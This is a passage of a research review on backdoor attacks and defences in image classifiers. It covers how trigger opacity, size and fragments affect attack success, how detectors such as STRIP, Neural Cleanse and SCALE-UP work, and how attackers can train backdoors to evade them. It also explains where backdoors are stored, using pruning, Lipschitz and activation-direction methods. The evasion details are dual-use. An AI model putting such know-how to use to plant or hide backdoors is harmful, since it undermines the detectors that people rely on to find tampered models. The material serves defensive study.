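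Their test of low poisoning rates is also relevant to partial triggers, because the attack failed on many of the triggered images. With 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, fewer than 70% of triggered images were classified as the target class. The AUROC was above 0.95 for the images where the attack succeeded, but only above 0.8 across all triggered images. An evaluation with partial triggers would need to report both figures, since most fragments will fail on some images.

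### Does a trigger have to be local and dominant?

Many detectors rely on two assumptions, that a trigger occupies a small region and that it affects the prediction more than the rest of the image does. STRIP depends mainly on the second. Gao and colleagues tested it with a faint Hello Kitty picture covering entire CIFAR-10 images, and it still separated triggered images from clean ones. The gap was tiny, though, with a maximum entropy of 0.0024 for triggered images and a minimum of 0.0035 for clean ones.

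The trigger covering the whole image therefore does not fully explain STRIP's near-random scores on WaNet. A more likely reason is that blending in an unwarped picture covers WaNet's slightly bent lines with normal ones. Without its noise test, the method of Fu and colleagues falls from an AUROC of 0.924 to 0.508 against WaNet on CIFAR-10, because no rectangle can separate the warping from the object.

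SentiNet relies on the trigger being fairly small. Chou and colleagues measured this with adversarial patches, which fool networks that have no backdoor. Once a patch covered more than about 35% of the image, they could make it transparent enough to escape detection while it still fooled the model about 90% of the time.

A small patch can also fail to dominate the prediction when attackers train a backdoor to respond to its trigger only on images from certain classes. Some papers call this a partial backdoor, but the trigger is complete. When Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on such a backdoor, triggered and clean images still had different entropy distributions. But they consider STRIP ineffective against it because a defender has no triggered images to compare with the clean ones. Februus reduced the success rate of another such backdoor from 97.95% to 15.24%, a much weaker result than with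 ordinary triggers.

An attacker who knows the detector can also train the backdoor to ignore altered triggers. When Guo and colleagues trained a network not to predict the target class for brightened triggered images, SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467. But slight random noise then stopped the trigger from working on many images, although the same noise had little effect on the ordinary backdoor. Gao and colleagues trained a similar backdoor against STRIP by giving random labels to blends of triggered and clean images. The backdoor worked on 99.95% of unblended triggered images, and blends made from triggered images had about the same entropy as blends made from clean ones. However, the entropy for clean images had risen above 3, close to the maximum for ten classes, and a defender could notice this without seeing the trigger.

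## How does the strength of the trigger in training change what activates the backdoor?

A network trained with a faint trigger usually also responds to a stronger version of it, while a network trained with a strong trigger responds less and less as the trigger fades. The same test image can therefore activate the backdoor in one network but not in another, even if both learned the same pattern in the same place.

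In 2020, Li and colleagues argued that attacks with a fixed trigger are vulnerable when the test trigger doesn't match the training one. Shokri Kalisa (2023), in a thesis at Delft, questioned whether the training and test triggers need the same strength. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a mismatch much more widely in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*.

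They tested seven attacks in 13 settings. The settings varied the opacity of a square patch, the width of three small pictures (a bomb, a flower and a Pokémon character), the opacity of two patterns that cover the whole image, and the strength of a wave pattern, colour reduction, JPEG compression, warping and three photo filters. For each setting, they trained a separate network at each of several trigger strengths, then tested every network at all of those strengths.

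The images came from MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Lin and colleagues sorted the CelebA faces into eight classes by whether the person was smiling, had their mouth slightly open and wore heavy makeup. They poisoned 10% of the CelebA training images and 5% of those in the other datasets. Most of the networks were ResNet-18, but they used a small convolutional network for MNIST.

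### Fading a square patch

The square patch gives the clearest results because only its opacity changes. These are some of the success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Training opacity | Tested at 0.3 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 0.7 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.9% | 21.6% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| 0.3 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.7 | 20.8% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
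| 1.0 | 10.3% | 46.5% | 97.0% | 100.0% |

The network trained at 0.3 assigned every image with a solid square to the target class, although its training data contained no solid squares. The network trained on solid squares did not respond to a square at 0.3. It assigned 10.3% of those images to the target class, which is about chance level, since the count apparently includes images that belong to that class. An MNIST network that Lin and colleagues trained and tested without any trigger scored 9.8%.

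With that 10% subtracted, the network trained on solid squares kept about (46.5 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 41%, of the trigger's effect at half opacity, and nearly all of it at 0.7. In the models that Lin and colleagues used to test defences, the drop at 0.7 was larger, with the attack success rate falling from 99.65% to 91.62%. Fading a trigger at test time can lower a detector's score faster than it lowers the attack success rate, so testing a detector only on full-strength triggers may overstate how well it works.

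The effect of a half-opacity trigger varies, even on one dataset. Lin and colleagues trained two sets of MNIST networks on square patches. Of the two networks trained at full opacity, one assigned 77% of images with a half-opacity square to the target class, and the other assigned 22%.

A solid square patch activates the backdoor on half the images at about half the opacity used in training, though this fraction varies a fair amount. On CIFAR-10, networks trained at opacities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 reach a 50% success rate at about 0.31, 0.39 and 0.51, estimated by interpolating between the results. On MNIST and the traffic signs, the ratio of the two opacities is mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

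The ratio is different for other triggers. Lin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a Hello Kitty picture blended over whole images at an opacity of 0.3. The picture activated the backdoor on 56% of images at an opacity of 0.2, but on only 14% at 0.15, half the training opacity.

A network can also learn too little from a faint trigger to respond reliably to a strong one. The CIFAR-10 network trained at 0.2 opacity reached only 25.9% on solid squares. This is still higher than the 13.3% it reached at 0.2 opacity, so it seems to have learned something about the square that was too weak to show up at that opacity.

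### Does the pattern hold for other triggers and networks?

A wave-pattern trigger can work better when it is stronger than the one used in training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on waves of amplitude 10 assigned 66% of images to the target class when tested at that amplitude, and 97% at amplitude 20. A network trained at amplitude 20 also assigned 97% to the target class when tested at amplitude 20. Testing the first network only with its training trigger would have underestimated the backdoor's success rate by about 30 percentage points.

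For WaNet, the warping attack, the success rate rose overall as the warping grew, but less regularly, with ups and downs. On MNIST and the traffic signs, JPEG compression worked as a trigger over a smaller range of strengths than other triggers did. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of those images, which compression hardly changes.

They repeated the square-patch experiment on four more convolutional networks and three vision transformers, at a poisoning rate of 10%, and found the same general pattern on all of them. One transformer, SimpleViT, had higher success rates throughout, which they attributed to its larger size. These results are some of the better evidence that the effect of opacity isn't limited to convolutional networks, but they don't establish how small a patch a transformer can learn.

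Lin and colleagues also tested photographs of physical triggers on networks that had learned digital ones. They used stickers of various sizes at various distances for the patches, and sheets of translucent pink plastic of various opacities for the whole-image patterns. Triggers larger or more opaque than the training trigger activated the backdoor, and weaker ones did not. Success rates were lower overall than in the digital tests.

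These results also help explain why brightening a patch's grey pixels did little harm in older work, and why a more opaque square worked better on the face recogniser. In both cases, the network seems to have responded to a stronger trigger than the one it learned. This explanation doesn't cover moving a patch, because that doesn't make the trigger stronger.

### Why the effect is lopsided

The stamping formula explains much of this. If a is the opacity, stamping the trigger changes the image by

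x′ − x = a · m · (p − x)

where m is now the mask of the solid patch. Raising a makes every change larger without altering its direction. Suppose, as a simplification, that the network's score for the target class rises in proportion, so that the trigger adds a · s. Here s is the amount that the solid trigger would add. If an image needs a score of M to switch to the target class, it switches when

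a · s > M

A network trained on solid triggers can satisfy this with any s above M. A network trained at an opacity of 0.25 needs s above 4M, so it has to learn a much steeper response to the same pattern. The solid trigger then adds more than four times the score needed. In a network trained on solid triggers, a quarter-strength trigger may add only a quarter of the score needed.

The 50% points fit this sketch fairly well. These points would be at half the training opacity if training always continued until the trigger added about twice the score that a typical image needs. The sketch also fits the failure of the faintest triggers, which require large weights. But real networks aren't linear, and the Hello Kitty result shows that the ratio can change with the pattern.

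Lin and colleagues give a related explanation based on activations. They used an existing method, NONE, to identify neurons that the backdoor had compromised, then compared those neurons' activations on clean images and on images with triggers at opacities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Stronger test triggers produced activations further from those of clean images. When the network had been trained on a stronger trigger, the activations for clean and triggered images were harder to separate. Replacing the network's usual activation function, ReLU, with a sigmoid didn't change the explanation.

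A graded response would look like this, which counts against the idea that the network checks for an exact copy of the trigger. Lin and colleagues call the failure of networks trained on strong triggers "overfitting", which may suggest more than they showed. The network needn't have learned anything too specific about solid squares, because the results would be the same if its response were strong enough to activate the backdoor for a solid square but too weak for a faint one.

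Lin and colleagues also projected the network's internal representations onto a two-dimensional map. Images with a solid trigger formed a tighter cluster than images with a half-opacity trigger, which looked more like clean images on the map. This evidence is weaker, partly because they give the network's training opacity as 0.5 in one place and 1.0 in another.

### A larger patch is not always a stronger one

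On small images, a trigger's size behaved similarly to its opacity. CIFAR-10 networks trained on bomb, flower and Pokémon triggers 5 pixels wide had success rates of 85%, 96% and 99.9% when the test triggers were 10 pixels wide. When the training triggers were 10 pixels wide and the test triggers 5, the rates were only 16%, 17% and 28%.

On CelebA, however, some of the larger patches failed completely. The images there are 128×128 pixels, and the table shows networks trained on patches 8 pixels wide:

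| Picture | Tested at 8 pixels | Tested at 12 pixels | Tested at 18 pixels | Tested at 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 34.1% |
| Flower | 99.8% | 37.2% | 28.8% | 29.1% |
| Pokémon | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The success rate on CelebA stayed near 28% even when the trigger had no visible effect, so the flower had become almost ineffective at 12 pixels wide. The bomb still worked at 18 pixels but not at 24, and the Pokémon worked at every size.

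Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of overlap. A patch affects only a small area, and if the large and small versions have too little in common, the large one can't activate a backdoor learned from the small one. To check this, they tested a circular patch, which failed in a similar way, and a fan-shaped flower, which worked better at larger sizes.

A more opaque patch has the same pattern in the same place with more contrast, but enlarging a patch can change what appears at each pixel. An enlarged flower has petals where the small flower had background, and thick outlines where it had thin ones. Although it covers more of the image, it may not contain anything that resembles the small flower. An enlarged plain square, however, would still contain the original square.

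This may also explain why the problem was worse on larger images. Enlarging a flower from 4 to 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 left the success rate at 84%, but enlarging one by almost the same proportion on CelebA, from 10 to 24 pixels, lowered the rate to 29%. Parts of the larger flower move by many more pixels, and a filter is only a few pixels wide. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so this explanation is only plausible.

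Shrinking the trigger gave more predictable results. For CelebA networks trained with any of the three pictures at 24 pixels wide, the same picture at 12 pixels had no effect. Halving the width removes three quarters of the area and most of the fine detail, so it isn't comparable to halving the opacity.

### Trigger inversion when the planted trigger doesn't work

Lin and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest pattern that sends images to a given class, on networks trained at different opacities. At a training opacity of 0.2, the planted trigger succeeded on 9.75% of images, which is chance level for ten classes. Neural Cleanse still found a pattern, with a mask sum of 593, that worked on 100% of images.

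The search did not necessarily uncover a hidden backdoor. A solid mask with that sum would cover 58% of a 32×32 image, and a partly transparent one would cover more. A pattern that large could cover the object and add features of the target class. The perfect success rate isn't informative either, because Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern with over 99% success on every class, even in a clean network.

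The anomaly index, which compares the mask for the target class with the masks for other classes, is more relevant. Its average was 2.1, give or take 1.3, and Neural Cleanse flags a class above 2. That is too close to the threshold to be convincing. Another series of runs gave these figures:

| Training opacity | Planted trigger's success | Recovered mask sum | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.75% | 592 | 2.8 |
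| 0.3 | 11.75% | 588 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 67.66% | 393 | 16.4 |
| 0.5 | 95.07% | 166 | 26.3 |
| 0.7 | 99.24% | 175 | 80.0 |
| 1.0 | 99.65% | 275 | 21.7 |

The recovered mask shrinks and the anomaly index jumps at the training strength where the planted trigger starts to work. The evidence for a backdoor is strong at strengths of 0.4 and above. At 0.2 and 0.3, Neural Cleanse would flag networks whose planted triggers had hardly any effect.

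Those two flags could be false alarms, or the networks could have learned a weak version of the trigger. The second explanation is plausible because the network trained at 0.2 in the opacity experiment responded a little to solid squares. But these networks seem to have learned faint triggers less well, since the one trained at 0.3 scored 11.75% here and its counterpart in the opacity experiment scored 98.7%. Stamping a solid square on test images would help to tell which explanation is right, as would running the same search on clean networks.

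Even the smallest mask in the table has the same sum as a solid square about 13 pixels wide. Neural Cleanse often gets stuck on large, faint patterns, so these mask sums are poor estimates of how much of the trigger the network needs.

Lin and colleagues tried to improve the search by requiring the recovered pattern to work at reduced opacity as well. This lowered the mask sum from 592 to 490 at a training opacity of 0.2, and from 166 to 88 at 0.5. But it also found smaller patterns for the other classes, so the target class stood out less in most cases. At a training opacity of 0.6, the anomaly index dropped from 43.7 to 0.5, so the modified search would have missed a backdoor that the original detected easily. The defender would also have to know the opacity the attacker used, which Lin and colleagues consider impractical.

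### Training on pieces and testing on the whole

A trigger can also be weak in training because parts of it are missing. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied this in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a network on their own data and a server averages their changes into a shared network. In the attack, four participants each poisoned their data with a different piece of the trigger, so no training image contained the whole trigger.

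The shared network still responded to the whole trigger more often than to any single piece. On MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, the success rate for the whole trigger became high while the rates for some pieces stayed low. Xie and colleagues show a handwritten 4 that the network classified correctly with any one of the four pieces added, but classified as a 2, the target class, with all four.

The simple scoring model can explain this. If each piece adds 2 to the target class's score and an image needs 6, no single piece is enough, but all four add 8. Averaging the participants' changes makes this pattern more likely because it dilutes the effect of each participant's training on its own piece.

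One example digit can't show how often the pieces fail, and a recent study suggests that they often work quite well. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. Their trigger was four short bars, and they tested every possible combination of bars. They compared networks whose attackers used single bars, overlapping pairs of bars or the whole trigger:

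| Trigger in training | Best single bar's success as a share of the whole trigger's (median) | Networks where one bar reached 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Single bars | 86% | 19 of 60 |
| Overlapping pairs | 62% | 5 of 60 |
| Whole trigger | 19% | 0 of 60 |

The less of the trigger each training image contained, the less of it the network needed at test time. Opacity has the same lopsided effect. A network trained to recognise a single bar must respond strongly to it, and the whole trigger contains that bar, whereas a network always trained with four bars can rely on all of them together.

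The networks trained on single bars had several triggers that partly worked, and none of these networks needed the complete set of bars. But training on pieces was less reliable. In 17 of those 60 networks, the whole trigger didn't reach 80% success, compared with 3 of the 60 trained on the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues found that most of these failures were in small convolutional networks, and that attackers could usually fix them by training longer.

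Lian and colleagues also dispute the claim by Xie and colleagues that splitting a trigger makes an attack stronger. Xie and colleagues compared four attackers with one piece each to one attacker with the whole trigger, so the split attack also had more attackers. When Lian and colleagues gave the whole trigger to the same number of attackers, they found that most of the advantage came from the additional attackers. Their result doesn't affect the finding that a network can respond to a whole trigger after seeing only its pieces.

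The networks trained on the whole trigger also provide a rare recent test of partial triggers in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the best single bar, a quarter of the trigger, had a median of 30% of the whole trigger's success rate on both network types. On MNIST, it had 25% on a convolutional network and 4% on a simpler, fully connected one. In every network where the whole trigger worked on at least 80% of images, some incomplete set of bars worked on more than 20%, so none of these networks needed all four bars either. The single-bar figures are for the best bar in each network, and an obstacle covering three bars at random would usually leave a less effective one.

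## Where in the network is the backdoor stored?

A backdoor is stored in the same weights as everything else the network has learned, so asking where it is stored only makes sense together with a test. Researchers mostly use two tests. In the first, they remove part of the network. If the trigger stops working, the backdoor needs that part. In the second, they artificially activate a part while the network processes a clean image. If the network then predicts the target class, activating that part is enough to cause the backdoor's behaviour.

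A part of the network may respond to the trigger without controlling the prediction, because one part can recognise the trigger while another changes the prediction. For example, one neuron might become active whenever a white square appears, while the prediction depends on other neurons that also respond to the square. Recordings of activations would single out the first neuron, but removing it would not change the prediction. In language models, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Forensics* that internal features that detect a trigger often don't control the behaviour it causes.

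An early result on traffic signs suggests a similar separation in image models. Gu and colleagues found that the backdoor in their US sign detector could survive retraining for another task. The trigger lowered the retrained network's accuracy by 25% on average, so the network evidently still detected it.

### Neurons that stay silent on clean images

Gu and colleagues also found neurons that the trigger activated but that stayed dormant on clean images. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, saw the same thing in a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, and turned the observation into a defence:

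1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the least active neuron, then the next, and so on.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean images has fallen by a set amount, which was four percentage points in their tests.

In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a whole map of activations, called a channel. Removing a "neuron" here means removing one channel.

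Pruning went through three phases. The first neurons pruned responded to neither clean nor triggered images, so removing them had no effect. The next neurons responded only to the trigger, and removing them sharply lowered the attack success rate while accuracy stayed the same. In the third phase, pruning reached neurons that responded to clean images, and accuracy began to fall.

Attack success dropped after Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, across two image tasks and a speech task. The backdoor didn't necessarily occupy most of the layer, because many of those neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, and the method removed them before reaching the neurons that affected the attack.

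By the end of pruning, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% on the face recogniser, but only from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. The sign attack was meant to cause any wrong answer rather than one target class, so its success rate is the share of the network's clean accuracy that the trigger destroys. Some of the remaining 35% could therefore be ordinary errors caused by a Post-it note on the sign.

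Pruning assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that clean images don't activate. Liu and colleagues built backdoored networks that violate this assumption, in which clean and triggered images activated the same small group of neurons. In the face recogniser, about 84% of the layer's neurons stayed dormant for both kinds of image. Pruning still removed the dormant neurons first, but by the time the attack success rate fell, accuracy on clean faces was below 23%.

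This backdoor was confined to a small part of the layer. Pruning failed because the backdoor shared its neurons with ordinary recognition. Liu and colleagues point out that the strength of a shared neuron's activation can still distinguish the two. A backdoor could also work by suppressing neurons that clean images normally activate, and a search for neurons that the trigger activates would miss it.

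Fine-tuning, or retraining on clean images, has the opposite weakness. It only changes the weights of neurons that are active on at least one training image, so it leaves dormant backdoor neurons unchanged. Fine-tuning alone lowered the ordinary traffic-sign backdoor's success rate only from 99.1% to 92.1%. When the backdoor used the same neurons as clean images, the rate fell from 89.9% to 41.9%. Liu and colleagues therefore pruned first and then fine-tuned, which lowered the success rate to between 29% and 37% for both sign backdoors and to 0% for both face backdoors. Accuracy on clean images fell very little or rose slightly.

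The face results are a poor test of the theory, though, because fine-tuning alone also reduced the ordinary face backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%. If the backdoor's neurons had been dormant on every clean image, fine-tuning should not have changed them. Presumably some of them were slightly active on clean faces.

### Neurons that are easy to disturb

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for backdoor neurons by multiplying each neuron's weights by (1 + δ) and its bias, a constant added to its weighted sum, by (1 + ξ). An optimiser chose each neuron's δ and ξ, within a limit ε, to make the network misclassify as many clean images as possible.

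Even with no trigger in the images, backdoored networks failed more easily than a clean one, and most of their errors were images assigned to the target class. Wu and Wang attribute this to a backdoor neuron that barely activates on clean images. Enlarging its weights and bias can raise its activation above zero, and the rest of the network then responds as if the trigger were present.

This is an imperfect form of the activation test because the optimiser perturbed every neuron at once. The clean network's errors were also concentrated in one class, though much less strongly. The result shows that the target class is unusually easy to reach by perturbing a backdoored network's neurons, but it doesn't show that any particular neuron is enough to reach it.

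To choose which neurons to remove, Wu and Wang gave each one a mask value m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. They then looked for the masks that minimise

α · loss(m) + (1 − α) · worst loss(m + δ, 1 + ξ)

on clean images. The first term is the ordinary loss of the masked network, and the second is its loss under the worst disturbance that the optimiser finds. Neurons that make the network fragile get low mask values, and the method removes those below 0.2.

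Wu and Wang tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, using 500 clean images. They compared it with Fine-Pruning on six attacks:

| Attack | Success before | After Fine-Pruning | After Wu and Wang's method | Accuracy before | After Fine-Pruning | After Wu and Wang's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100.0% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 93.7% | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| Blended whole-image pattern | 100.0% | 65.4% | 0.5% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
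| Different trigger for each image, one target class | 98.5% | 20.7% | 0.9% | 93.9% | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Different trigger for each image, several target classes | 92.9% | 32.4% | 0.9% | 94.1% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| Patch on correctly labelled images | 99.9% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 93.8% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Wave pattern | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 93.6% | 91.6% | 93.4% |

The method stopped the blended backdoor almost completely by removing 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons, or 4.8%. Removing about 5% was also enough for the BadNets patch. This suggests that the blended backdoor is not spread through the whole network, even though its pattern covers the whole image. Fine-Pruning targeted only dormant neurons in one layer, and it left the blended backdoor working on 65% of images.

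Which neurons the method removes matters more than how many. With a stronger search for disturbances, it removed 296 neurons and the blended attack succeeded on 31% of images. With a smaller disturbance limit and searches of increasing strength, it removed 159, 188 and 235 neurons, and the attack succeeded on 65%, 13% and 1% of images, respectively. These were separate runs that may have removed different neurons, so the figures don't form a true curve of attack success against neurons removed. But they suggest that a backdoor can still work on many images after losing some of its neurons, as it can when part of the trigger is missing.

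The effect of pruning a given number of neurons can also depend on the layer. Wu and Wang pruned a small four-layer network trained on MNIST. Removing two neurons from its second layer reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.4% and left accuracy at 99.0%. Removing 150 neurons from the fully connected layer near the output left the success rate at 4.4% and reduced accuracy to 92.5%. In this network, the backdoor seems to have relied on a few early neurons, close to where the trigger is recognized, and then spread across many later neurons that also helped recognize digits.

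### Looking for the backdoor in the weights alone

Both of these methods need clean images. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, tried to find backdoor channels from the weights alone. They used the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that caused it. A channel with a high Lipschitz constant can react strongly to a small change in the image, as a small trigger requires.

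Computing the exact constant for a channel deep in a network is hard, but an upper limit is easy to get. It is the sensitivity of the channel's own weights multiplied by the maximum sensitivities of all earlier layers. Channels in the same layer share those earlier layers, so comparing them only requires their own weights. If σₖ is the sensitivity of channel k, the method removes the channel when

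σₖ > μ + u · s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities in that layer, and u is a number the defender chooses. For example, if the sensitivities followed a normal distribution and u were 3, an ordinary layer would lose only about one channel in 740. The method can therefore work only if the backdoor depends on a few channels that stand out.

Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with BadNets on CIFAR-10 and measured how much the trigger changed each channel's activations, averaged over test images. In some layers, a few channels changed extremely, and most of these also had unusually high upper bounds on their sensitivity. They report that removing channels with high bounds greatly reduced the success of several attacks with a negligible loss of accuracy.

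The link between sensitivity and the trigger fits the earlier argument about linear classifiers, in which halving a trigger's magnitude doubled the weights needed to flip a prediction. It also suggests that a large, bold trigger might leave no unusually sensitive channels to find, because it changes the image so much that ordinary weights may be enough to flip the prediction.

The number of neurons involved also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024) wrote a backdoor directly into a network's weights using a single neuron in each layer before the output.

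### From neurons to directions

Pruning treats every neuron as a separate unit, but a network can represent a trigger as a slight change across many neurons. Suppose a layer has 400 neurons. A trigger that raises one of them by 2 moves the layer's activations by a distance of 2. A trigger that raises all 400 by 0.1 moves them just as far, since √(400 × 0.1²) = 2, but no single neuron would look suspicious.

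The backdoor direction covers both cases. Researchers run each image through the network twice, once without the trigger and once with it, and average the change in the activations of a layer:

r = (1/N) · Σ ( h(x′ᵢ) − h(xᵢ) )

Here h(x) is the list of activations for image x, x′ is the same image with the trigger, and N is the number of images. This average equals the mean activation with the trigger minus the mean activation without it. Each layer has its own direction, and computing a direction this way requires the trigger.

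Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, used it to study vision transformers. Defences designed for convolutional networks work much less well on these models. Their transformers keep a vector of numbers for each tile of the image, plus a summary vector that collects information from all the tiles and is used to make the prediction. Each of the 12 blocks adds its results to these vectors. The researchers downloaded backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet from BackdoorBench.

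They tested the direction in three ways. They added it to the activations of clean images, subtracted it from those of triggered images, and edited the weights so that the network could no longer produce it. For each model, they used the layer at which the effect of adding and subtracting rose most sharply. These are the averages over the 33 models whose triggers worked on at least 90% of images:

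| Intervention | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to the summary vector | Clean images assigned to the target class | – | 67.6% |
| Add to all vectors | Clean images assigned to the target class | – | 93.7% |
| Subtract from the summary vector | Triggered images classified correctly | 2.1% | 21.3% |
| Subtract from all vectors | Triggered images classified correctly | 2.1% | 53.8% |
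| Edit the weights | Triggered images assigned to the target class | 97.7% | 6.7% |
| Edit the weights | Triggered images classified correctly | 2.1% | 64.7% |
| Edit the weights | Clean images classified correctly | 82.8% | 82.0% |

Adding one fixed vector was therefore nearly as effective as the trigger itself, and removing that vector stopped most of the backdoors. The pruning studies tested few of their neurons individually in both of these ways.

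### What the weight edit removes

The edit replaces each matrix of weights W that writes into the vectors with

W − r̂r̂ᵀW

where r̂ is the direction scaled to a length of 1. Whatever the matrix would have written along r̂ is gone, and everything at right angles to r̂ stays as it was. Karayalçin and colleagues applied this to the layer that first turns tiles into vectors and to every block after it. The edit therefore shows that the network needs the direction, but not which block produces it.

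It failed only for the blended attack on CIFAR-100, where one backdoor still worked on 53.9% of images, down from 99.5%. In every other case, the success rate fell below 5%.

The unchanged clean accuracy hides some damage. The target class makes up only 1% of the CIFAR-100 test images, so a model could stop recognising it completely and lose at most one percentage point. Karayalçin and colleagues also list recall, apparently for the target class, meaning the share of its genuine images that the model recognises. On CIFAR-100 with 5% of the training data poisoned, the edit had these effects:

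| Attack | Success before → after | Target-class recall before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 78.7% → 0.0% | 91% → 70% |
| SSBA, a faint disturbance of each image | 98.0% → 0.1% | 89% → 74% |
| BPP, a slight reduction in colours | 98.2% → 0.0% | 73% → 38% |
| WaNet, a slight warping | 75.8% → 0.0% | 75% → 14% |
| TrojanNN, a patch computed to excite chosen neurons | 99.7% → 0.0% | 90% → 0% |

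After the edit, the TrojanNN model apparently never correctly predicted the target class. A model that never predicts the target class has an attack success rate of zero even if it still recognises the trigger. The edit must have done more than suppress target-class predictions, because the model classified 55.7% of triggered images correctly afterwards and almost none before. But the direction clearly contains evidence for the target class as well as the trigger.

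This follows from defining the direction as the average difference between triggered and clean images. In later layers, the prediction has already begun to change, so the average also includes the difference between the target class and some other class. Karayalçin and colleagues raise the same possibility for late layers, where subtracting the direction might simply stop the model from ever predicting the target class. It is therefore hard to separate the recognition of a trigger from the change in the prediction using this direction alone.

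### Layer by layer

The effect of the direction depends on the layer and the kind of trigger. For fixed triggers, such as patches and blended pictures, adding the direction to all vectors worked best in the earliest layers. Adding it to the summary vector did almost nothing in those layers, but the effect rose sharply over two or three later layers, which differed between attacks.

The early result doesn't show that the backdoor is stored in the early layers. At the first step, the network has only converted tiles of pixels into vectors with a linear formula. The average difference between images with and without a fixed patch is therefore essentially the patch itself, minus an average background. Adding that difference to a clean image is much like stamping the trigger on it, so it would be surprising if it didn't activate the backdoor.

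The summary vector is better evidence because it starts with no information about the image. A sharp rise in its effect shows roughly where the network combines scattered signs of the trigger into one signal that can influence the prediction. For SSBA, the rise occurred around the fifth or sixth layer on all three datasets. The signal reached the summary vector earlier for SSBA, WaNet and BPP than for fixed triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect a subtle disturbance of the whole image in each tile separately, whereas a patch or picture looks different in different tiles and requires position-specific detectors.

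Two other transformer designs trained with BadNets and WaNet showed a similar pattern. The BadNets patch influenced the summary only in the last few layers, while the WaNet warping influenced it from about the middle layers onward.

Patch and subtle triggers also differed in how closely other image changes reproduced their effects inside the network. Karayalçin and colleagues computed faint changes that altered the predicted class of clean CIFAR-100 images, then compared the resulting shifts in activation with the backdoor direction. For the subtle triggers, WaNet and BPP, changes that led to the target class shifted activations in a similar direction from the middle layers onward. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the average similarity in the sixth layer was 0.68 for WaNet and 0.80 for BPP, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For the BadNets patch, it was 0.05 in that layer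 and only 0.29 in the last layer listed. Faint changes that lead to the target class apparently shift activations much as a subtle trigger does, but differently from a visible patch.

They also looked for signs of the backdoor in the weights, without images or a known trigger, by checking whether early layers write unusually strongly along the vector that the final layer uses to recognise a class. This test exposed WaNet and BPP easily, gave borderline results for SSBA, and failed for patches such as TrojanNN. In the networks with subtle triggers, a shortcut to the target class seems to begin in the early layers. A patch must reach the target class by a longer route, or at least by one that this test can't detect.

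### Subtracting the trigger while the network runs

In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) also used directions in convolutional networks to recover the correct label of a triggered image without changing any weights. Their method, FIRE, subtracts the backdoor direction from the activations in one layer and passes the result through the remaining layers.

They first computed directions from 100 pairs of images with known triggers, then tried subtracting them at five depths. The table gives the accuracy on triggered images for four attacks on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10:

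| Attack | No defence | After first layer | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | After block 4 | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 5.3% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 91.8% |
| Blended pattern | 0.2% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% | 93.6% |
| WaNet warping | 3.9% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% | 91.2% |
| Different trigger for each image | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% | 91.3% |

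A patch or a blended picture changes every image in nearly the same way, so subtracting the average change in the first layer removes the trigger, which is close to cleaning the image itself. Warping moves different pixels in different images and produces a common shift only after the second block. Triggers that differ for each image don't produce one until the fourth. By then the network must have turned many different patterns into one internal signal, which is good evidence that a direction can represent more than a trigger's pixels.

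Ahlers and colleagues found similar depths on German traffic signs and on a 34-layer network. In 10 of their 21 combinations of network, dataset and attack, the best depth brought accuracy to within one percentage point of its level on clean images. The worst result was on traffic signs with the attack that uses a different trigger for each image, where accuracy reached 84.1%, compared with 97.5% on clean images.

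Ahlers and colleagues think repair works best at the earliest point where the trigger has become a stable shift, before later layers discard information about the real object. Knowing the direction of the shift accurately doesn't help once the network has lost the details that distinguish a deer from a horse. The best depth for repair therefore isn't necessarily where the network changes its prediction.

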